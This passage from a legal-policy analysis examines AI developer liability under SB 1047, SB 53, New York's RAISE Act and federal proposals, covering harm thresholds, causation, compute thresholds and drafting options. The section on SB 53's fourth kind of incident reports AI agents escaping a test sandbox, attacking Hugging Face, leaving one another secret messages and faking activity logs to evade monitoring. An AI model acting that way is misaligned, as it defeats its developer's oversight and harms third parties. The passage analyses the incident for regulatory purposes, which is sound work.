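Supporters of a reasonable-care duty can point to more than a century in which courts have applied the same test to railways, aircraft and computer security. The test adjusts as safeguards get cheaper, and it lets a developer explain why it made a difficult choice. A fixed list of requirements written in 2024 might not have covered an attack coordinated by hundreds of agents.

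Developers have good reason to worry about hindsight, however, because jurors in an AI case will already know that the disaster happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those asked to decide in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking precautions.

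This is worse for a general-purpose model because people use it for millions of different tasks, so after an accident an expert can nearly always suggest one more test that would have revealed the problem. Under Hand's formula, very large potential losses also justify expensive precautions that reduce the risk only slightly. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a $20 million safeguard pays for itself by cutting the probability by 1 in 50,000. Almost every affordable precaution would then look compulsory, and a duty of care would come close to strict liability.

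The burden of proof should usually prevent that result. A claimant can't just assert that a safeguard would have reduced the risk by 1 in 50,000, because nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an unprecedented disaster. The claimant also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. These requirements protect developers from speculative claims, but they could leave victims without compensation when a real danger was impossible to measure.

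The familiar test looks workable for containment, monitoring and ignored warnings, where courts can examine security practices and records of earlier failures. A developer that repeatedly loses control of agents and doesn't use a practical way to restrain them will probably be found in breach. The objection about unpredictability is much stronger for rare criminal misuse of a released model. Judges may respond by limiting the duty, as in *Modisette*, and if such cases do reach juries, different juries could disagree about almost identical facts.

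## When a harm or risk counts as "critical" or "catastrophic"

In frontier AI laws, "critical harm" and "catastrophic risk" cover only harms that reach a certain size, happen in certain ways and have a certain connection to a developer's model. A developer can be careless without causing or risking such a harm. The Hugging Face break-in was far too small to meet any of the definitions, but California may still have been entitled to a report of it, because one kind of reportable incident in SB 53 doesn't require injury or damage.

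### The definitions side by side

| Text | People | Money | Routes to the harm | Link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, "critical harm" | "Mass casualties" | $500 million of damage | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model under limited supervision; "other grave harms" | Caused or materially enabled |
| First RAISE text, "critical harm" | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | The same kinds of weapon; crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | Caused or materially enabled |
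| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon; cyberattack or listed crime by an unsupervised model; model evading control | Materially contribute |
| Current New York and Illinois laws | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties". "Casualties" normally includes the injured, and a federal law on assistance to police defines a mass killing as three or more deaths, so a prosecutor could argue for a low figure. But the bill treated mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million of damage. At $10 million per life, the round figure used earlier, that equals 50 deaths. A court would therefore probably hesitate to apply the phrase to an accident that killed five people.

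SB 53 leaves less room for argument. A July 2025 draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final law lowered it to 50. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 30 of one and 25 of the other would be enough. But nothing in the text lets a court combine casualties with property damage, so a disaster that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

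How a harm comes about matters as much as the numerical thresholds. SB 1047 covered a model that gave a person "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a power grid and directed every step, the developer could argue that the attack doesn't count because the gang was supervising the model. The state would have to answer that "oversight" means oversight by somebody trying to prevent harm, which is hard to reconcile with the neutral word "supervision".

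### Which losses count as damage to property

In SB 53 the California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible" and excluded any loss in the value of equity. A fall in a company's share price therefore doesn't count, but the destruction of its data should. SB 53 doesn't require the loss to be physical, which avoids a problem in insurance law. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that lost its database in a computer crash had suffered no "direct physical loss".

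Copied data is a harder case, because the owner still has the original. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing one destroys the owner's interest in it. A court could therefore find a large loss if agents published a drug company's secret formulas, but little or none if they copied a file that nobody else ever read.

A cyberattack might reach $1 billion only if business interruption counts. If an attack closed thousands of factories for a day, they might lose $1.2 billion in profits but no machines or files. The developer would argue that profits a company never earned are not its property. It could cite *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails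 hadn't damaged them or impaired their functioning. The court did not treat the staff time Intel lost as an injury to the computers.

The state could reply that the Legislature excluded only equity, which suggests that it meant to count other financial losses. That argument is reasonable but probably not strong enough, because the loss must still be of "property". The phrase in the first RAISE text, "rights in money or property", favoured the state more, at least where the attack stopped customers from paying for goods they had already received. SB 1047's infrastructure clause used only the word "damage", which could have covered lost profits too.

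### One incident or many

Under SB 53, the deaths or losses must arise from "a single incident". SB 1047 had no such limit and expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks" on infrastructure. The first version of RAISE didn't require a single incident either.

Courts have had to count events in insurance cases because many policies set a limit or deductible for each "occurrence". After two planes destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder argued that there had been two occurrences, which would have doubled the limit. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire* (2003), the Second Circuit held that there was only one under a form that grouped losses from "one series of similar causes". Where the insurer had not agreed to a definition, the question went to a jury, and in 2004 jurors found two occurrences for nine insurers. The count for the same attack therefore depended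 on the wording, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident".

California and New York courts also tend to count occurrences differently. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court held that hundreds of diesel fuel thefts could be a single occurrence if they were part of one organised scheme. New York courts look more closely at time, place and whether one event led to the next. In *Arthur A. Johnson v. Indemnity Insurance* (1959), New York's highest court counted two accidents when two walls near a construction site collapsed less than an hour apart in the same rainstorm.

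Suppose agents running on one model break into ten hospital networks and destroy $150 million of data at each. If the agents were working together on one task, a California court would probably count one incident with a loss of $1.5 billion. If ten unrelated users had launched them separately over a year, the state could argue that the attacks were still one incident because they shared a cause, such as a flaw in the model. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument, because nearly everything a model does can be traced to its training, and the word "single" would then exclude almost nothing. Insurance cases are only a rough guide, because judges usually read an unclear policy in the customer's favour but must construe SB 53 liberally.

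### Enabling and contributing

"Materially contribute" seems to require less than ordinary negligence law, under which a plaintiff must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his death did not "result from" the heroin and observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser causal link.

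"Materially" presumably excludes trivial help. California's substantial-factor test for causation in negligence has a similar threshold. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state's Supreme Court said that even a very minor force can be a substantial factor if it does cause harm, but an infinitesimal or theoretical one cannot.

"Enable" may be narrower than "contribute", because it usually means making something possible. Suppose a group would have needed two years to make a biological weapon, and a model's help cuts that to one. The model has contributed materially to the attack, but a developer could argue that it didn't enable an attack that would have happened anyway. The state would answer that "materially enable" includes making something much easier, and that the extra year might have given the police time to find the group. The state has the better argument,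 because ignoring speed would excuse help that mattered a great deal.

The first text of the RAISE Act added conditions for harm inflicted by another person. The developer's activities must have been a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct must have been reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. The developer must also have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means, such as a different design or better security. These conditions would have helped developers in nearly every case of criminal misuse, because few crimes are a *probable* consequence of releasing a model that millions of people use lawfully.

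New York's current law drops those conditions, but anyone who sues for negligence must still prove causation under the ordinary rules. "Materially contribute" defines the risks that a developer must plan for and report.

### Information that anybody can find

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that is already public. SB 1047's exclusion covered information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model, while SB 53's covers information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model.

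SB 53 no longer mentions the ordinary person, so a developer could rely on a journal article that only a specialist would find or understand. The words "substantially similar form" help the state more, because a model might combine facts from a hundred articles into one set of instructions and then correct a user's mistakes. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court saw a "vast difference" between records scattered among courthouses and a computerised summary of them. The case concerned the privacy of criminal records, but the same reasoning would let a court treat the model's instructions as new even if every fact in them was public.

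SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on whether a developer can cite another AI model as an alternative source of the same information. SB 1047 would have let a developer cite a model too small for the bill to cover. SB 53 doesn't accept any foundation model as the alternative source, so a developer can't defend its model by showing that a free one gives the same answers. The exclusion doesn't help a developer when a model carries out a cyberattack itself, because the harm then comes from the model's actions rather than from information it provided.

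### How likely a "foreseeable and material risk" must be

SB 53 doesn't say how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as catastrophic. "Foreseeable" in negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be predictable, so most of the argument will be about "material". That word has long been used in disclosure laws, which suits a transparency statute.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a patient that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The D.C. Circuit held that a jury could find the risk material, and said that a very small chance of death or serious disability may be significant. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court similarly held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on how likely the merger is and how important it would be to the company.

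Under that approach, the probability required falls as the possible harm grows, much as in *Ethyl*. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths would almost certainly be material. Neither case sets a minimum probability, and a court would probably expect some evidence that the danger is real before requiring a developer to plan for it.

### How far "other grave harms" reaches

SB 1047's list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity". Courts usually limit a general phrase to things like those listed before it, which requires them to decide what the listed things have in common. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal arbitration law's exception for "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" in interstate commerce covered only transport workers, so a salesman at an electronics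 store had to arbitrate.

A developer could cite *Circuit City* to argue that because every listed harm involves a weapon, an attack or a crime, the catch-all covers only harms that do too. But the common feature named in the bill was severity. If a supervised model gave a chemical plant the wrong settings and the explosion killed 200 people, there would be no intentional crime or cyberattack, but the harm would be as severe as those listed, so a court should have included it. A stolen election would probably have fallen outside the catch-all unless it led to mass violence, because there is no obvious way to compare its severity with that of casualties or property damage.

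### A safety plan, a report and a penalty

Legislators use these definitions for different purposes, and a high threshold has a different effect in each.

In a safety plan, the threshold determines which dangers a developer should study. It does little to protect the company, because the plan covers disasters that haven't happened. The Midas Project could therefore accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported, without alleging any harm.

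Using the same threshold to trigger reports can defeat the law's purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But officials would know about an accident that killed more than 50 people even if the developer didn't report it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this criticism of all three state laws, which they say define a critical safety incident identically. If near misses fall below the threshold, the public depends on what companies choose to reveal. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua.

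The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of one person or "serious harm to property", with no minimum monetary amount.

When liability requires a high threshold of harm, companies are protected from penalties for ordinary accidents, which are left to negligence law. SB 1047 was less protective than its definition of critical harm suggests. The developer's duty concerned the *risk* of critical harm, but the main penalty applied to a violation that caused any death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that carelessly created a risk of catastrophe could therefore have owed 10% of its training cost after a much smaller accident. A higher threshold would give companies less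 protection under the Illinois bill that would shield some developers from liability for critical harms, because the shield covers only harms above the threshold.

### Classifying the Hugging Face break-in

| Definition | What the break-in seems to satisfy | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights, causing death or injury | Unauthorised access to computers | Known access to a frontier model's weights; death or injury |
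| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | Unsupervised cyberattack; agents evaded control | More than 50 victims or $1 billion |
| SB 53: loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| SB 53: deception that subverts the developer's controls | Agents faked activity logs; the test was of hacking skill | Whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
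| SB 1047: critical harm | Probable computer crime under limited supervision | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| SB 1047: safety incident | Behaviour nobody requested; failure of controls | Whether it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
| First RAISE text: critical harm | Probable computer crime without human intervention | 100 victims or $1 billion |
| First RAISE text: safety incident | The same as for an SB 1047 safety incident | Whether it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk |

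The size thresholds are easy to apply. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. A prosecutor would have a weak argument that SB 53's second kind of incident covers any "harm" from a catastrophic risk, however small. The law defines such a risk as one of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss, so the risk hasn't materialised until one of those happens.

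The drafting history is also a reason not to read the first three kinds of incident broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that late amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which includes intrusions into model weights that damage property. But that definition mainly determines which employees the chapter protects and doesn't expand the duty to report.

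### The argument over SB 53's fourth kind of incident

The fourth kind covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to cause actual harm.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion in July, partly on the reading that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

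That reason reads the exclusion too broadly, because the exclusion applies only to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably satisfied. A developer would reply that a hacking test invites a model to get around security, including the developer's own. But OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside the test environment, so a court should reject that argument unless the test instructions allowed them to leave it.

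Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. According to Pho, the evaluator METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified. If the agents faked the logs to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, the state can probably prove deception. If they did it only to get a better test score, OpenAI could argue that they weren't trying to subvert its monitoring, though the state would answer that false logs subvert it regardless of the agents' purpose.

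The last element is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in too remote from mass injury or billion-dollar damage, and point out that almost any gain in capability raises the risk somewhat. Under the best contrary reading, the element depends on what the incident *demonstrates*, so the damage in July doesn't matter. Hundreds of agents escaped isolation, coordinated an attack on another company and falsified records that could have exposed them. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and people can't stop a dangerous attack if they can't trust the logs.

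The state would still need an expert to explain how much the risk had increased and from what baseline. It would also have to tie that increase to the deception, because the statute requires the deception to occur in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk. On the public evidence, a court could reasonably decide either way. Snow's view was sensible when he gave it, but the log evidence weakens it considerably. The 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI's duty could also depend on when it learned about the false logs.

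Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several "pathways". He is probably right about the duty to report. SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It didn't require deception or say the increase had to be material. The first version of RAISE used nearly the same test. OpenAI could still have denied that the risk had increased, but it would have had fewer elements to dispute.

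A penalty for the break-in itself would have been harder to get, because the state would have had to prove that OpenAI violated one of SB 1047's duties, most likely by failing to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the state proved that, the penalty clause would not have required $500 million of damage, and the theft of five datasets might have been enough.

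## How to draft a duty that courts can enforce

A legislature that wanted to bring back a duty of care for AI developers would have to decide how much of it to fix in advance and how much to leave to judges. Legal economists have worked out when each choice costs less. For AI, their reasoning favours combining numerical thresholds for who is covered, specific instructions for routine work such as testing agents, and an open-ended duty for dangers that nobody can list yet.

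### What precision costs

Economists who study law contrast standards with rules. A rule is any legal test whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a bright-line threshold. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner argued that precise rules make disputes cheaper and outcomes easier to predict. But lawmakers must first gather information and agree on the wording. A precise rule also catches some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct and goes out of date sooner than a vague one.

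In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Colin Diver (1983) compared three ways of deciding when airline pilots must stop flying. A ban on flying after a pilot's sixtieth birthday is easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets sick younger ones keep flying. A ban on anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the purpose better but invites an argument about every pilot. Long tables combining age, experience and medical measurements would be more accurate than an age limit, but hard to write and use. The threshold of 10^26 operations works much like the age limit. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text banned risky releases in nearly the same words as Diver's "unreasonable risk" rule.

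In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that the choice between a rule and a standard should depend on how often people will apply the law. Lawmakers can work out what the law requires once, when they write a rule, or they can write a standard and leave others to work it out each time the question comes up. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper overall after more than F/s uses.

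Suppose a detailed rule on isolating the machines used to test hacking agents costs a state $10 million to research and write, and saves developers $2,000 in legal and engineering advice per test compared with a duty of "reasonable care". The rule pays for itself after 5,000 tests, which takes three months if developers run 20,000 a year between them. A rule fixing the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe is a much worse investment. If it costs $100 million to write and saves $5 million in expert evidence per lawsuit, it pays for itself only after 20 lawsuits, and there may never be any.

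Kaplow counted how often people must decide how to behave, as well as how often cases reach court. Developers decide how to contain agents every day, even if agents seldom escape, so the rarity of disasters does not by itself show that AI needs standards.

Rapid change in testing methods is a better argument for standards. If the isolation rule lasted only two months, developers would have applied it about 3,300 times, too few to recover its cost. Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, call the same difficulty an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad policies, while those who wait leave the public exposed.

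The main reason to combine fixed minimum precautions with a broader duty is the gravity of the harm. Kaplow noted that rulings gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, but that takes a series of cases, which here could mean a series of catastrophes. But a wrong rule would be unusually harmful if it let a developer ignore an obvious danger that the rule didn't mention.

### What the numbers now in use catch

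California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, while the European Union's AI Act relies on computing alone. Two bills in Congress use different thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would add tests of how much a company spends on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*).

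| Law or bill | Computing | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |
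| AI Kill Switch Act | Generally, at least $100 million of computing | At least $500 million a year from AI |

If a computing threshold covers only a few models when a law passes, it will soon cover many more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26.

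The threshold can also miss capable models, because a developer can use more computing after training by letting a model reason for longer or by running hundreds of copies at once, as in the Hugging Face attack. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this weakens any law based on training. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. The state laws partly fix that, because they count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They don't count the computing a finished model uses when it runs. More training computing also doesn't always produce a more capable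 model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training computing than the weaker GPT-4.5.

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, creates a wider gap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most generated by its R1 model, to train several much smaller models. One that could run on a good home computer scored 55.5% on a difficult mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Training it probably took less than a hundredth of 10^26 operations. New York's first RAISE text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, but the surviving laws have no such clause.

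The computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Ball put efficiency gains at about 400% a year. Even if the computing needed only falls to a quarter of the previous year's level, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 6 × 10^24 in two years.

A legislature that wants to keep covering only the leading companies has to raise the threshold as they use more computing. If it wants to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as that ability takes less computing to achieve. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the official could adjust them only for the first purpose.

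The revenue test spares universities and most start-ups, and a company can tell from its accounts whether it meets the test. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without a product. A company like that would escape the main duties in all three state laws however powerful its models were. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, because the spending test applies only to companies that also have $50 million in revenue. The state laws also use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales suddenly rise doesn't face the main duties until the following January.

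### Why simple thresholds are still worth having

A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter for selecting models for closer study, not as a measure of danger. Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is weaker against that use.

The law could instead cover models with a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons. That would fit the danger better, but every developer, even a small company with a harmless model, would have to run expensive tests to learn whether the law applied. A developer could also stay outside the law by testing badly.

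Ball prefers to regulate the company rather than the model, because companies change their models almost weekly and a threshold based on models will eventually cover smaller firms. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. That would cover Safe Superintelligence, but also a company that spends heavily on modest systems.

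Mistakes in a coverage threshold are tolerable if the threshold is used only to determine which developers have extra duties, because a developer just below it must still take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. The same mistakes would be much more serious if the threshold were used to determine whether a release was safe.

### Ways of combining rules and standards

**A rebuttable presumption** lets a regulator set a numerical threshold and still hear arguments against the result, as courts do with market shares in merger cases. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also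 designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A poorly chosen threshold therefore doesn't by itself decide which models are covered. But developers may rarely succeed in rebutting the presumption, because they have to show that a danger is absent when nobody agrees on how to measure it.

**A safe harbour** gives a company legal protection for taking certain steps. Ball proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from negligence and similar claims over customers' misuse of their models. Companies would know what they had to do, and the certifiers could compete to find better methods. But a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing by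 lowering their standards. The protection would not have covered OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because it applies only to misuse by customers and no customer was involved.

**Agency updates** keep the numbers in a statute from becoming outdated. SB 1047 would have required them every year, whereas section 22757.14 of SB 53 provides only for recommendations. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but companies will lobby it to exempt them. Recommendations leave the decision to elected lawmakers, who may ignore them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks that risk matters less in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, than in Congress, where even an agreed correction can take years. After the Supreme Court's decision on greenhouse-gas permits, a drafter who wants an agency to change a number should explicitly authorize it to do so in the statute.

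Frameworks that developers write themselves draw on the knowledge of the people who build the models, and they can change as quickly as the technology. But a developer can promise very little in one. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from writing that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.

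**Outside audits** can help officials tell whether a company has kept its promises, which they can't easily do on their own. According to Latham & Watkins, an auditor in Illinois will be able to see unredacted documents and must report every material deviation and the reasons for it. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The audit measures compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI safety.

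The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies. A licensed verifier would judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is surprisingly weak. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and creates an expected loss of $1 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that loss. The model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without the safeguard, even though Hand's formula would require the developer to install it because it reduces the expected loss by $500 million.

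Colorado came closest to combining a general duty with specific steps. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which happens when an AI system used for decisions such as hiring or lending treats people unfairly because of race, sex or a similar characteristic. A company that took specified steps, such as assessing a system's impact and keeping a risk-management programme, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The company therefore knew which steps would largely protect it from liability. Because the presumption was rebuttable, the attorney general could still act against a company that had completed the paperwork but ignored an obvious bias.

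Businesses objected to the expense of all that documentation. Colorado's lawmakers postponed the duty from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, based mainly on notices and disclosures, that is due to start in January 2027. The duty therefore seems never to have applied to anybody. As in California and New York, the legislature dropped the duty of care but kept transparency requirements. Colorado's original text is still useful to drafters, but no court interpreted the presumption, so there is no evidence of how it works in practice.

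### What legislators and companies are proposing

OpenAI's August request to California would extend SB 53 to models in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The word "could" would usefully bring in near misses that SB 53's high thresholds leave out. The word "and" narrows the proposal considerably, because an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any records would not fit the description. An agent that took over OpenAI's own systems would not fit either, because those systems don't belong to a third party. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout a model's development, which would be a real duty of conduct if California wrote it precisely.

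Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants federal law to do much more. In June he argued that it was time to go beyond transparency and test frontier models as regulators test aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The waiting period is close to a pure rule and would be easy to check once somebody had defined "much stronger", but that definition would have all the problems of the computing threshold.

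The Senate came closest to a federal duty of care in September. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". The plan would also have let the government block a dangerous release, subject to challenge in federal court, and would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, adds that companies would have had to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks".

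The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). President Trump had already suggested that existing powers were enough.

A separate group of senators wants to make it easier to hold companies liable after harm occurs. Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply the criminal penalties for hacking to companies that use an agent to commit crimes (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). He introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Democrat (Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,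 lawmakers say* (2026)). The civil part may add less than it appears to, because people can already sue developers for negligence under state law. A uniform federal claim might help claimants, but developers would benefit more if the bill displaced ordinary negligence claims. The criminal part is newer, though Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, warned the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent and were written with human defendants in mind.

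Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a model bill that would do so for catastrophic harm, on the ground that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous and the companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, no jury has to decide which precautions were sensible, which is the hardest question in this field. A claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Damages also deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 5% of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest.

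Some critics of these plans say regulation will slow American companies while China catches up, as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued at Hawley's hearing. Others suspect the companies of writing rules that suit themselves. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture".

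The charge of regulatory capture applies more to some parts of the plan than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost about the same for a company with 200 employees as for one with 20,000, so they burden smaller competitors most, and Anthropic already has evaluators in place. A waiting period for much stronger models would restrain the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Drafters can reduce the risk of capture by applying the expensive duties only to the biggest spenders, as the FRONTIER Act does. That doesn't answer the worry about China, which depends on how long a precaution delays a model. A 90-day wait matters much more there than disconnecting a test machine, which takes very little time.

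The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly, while the testing methods and qualified assessors meant to replace them take years to develop. A federal bill could avoid a gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal standards are ready.

### A drafting sequence and a sample clause

Drafters should settle coverage first, since a company needs to know whether to read the rest. Next they can list the precautions that nearly every expert already accepts, and only then write the general duty, which has to cover whatever the list leaves out. The factors and the burden of proof tell a court how to apply that duty. Drafters also have to decide what a court may do before anyone is hurt, and who may change the numbers. A clause along these lines might read:

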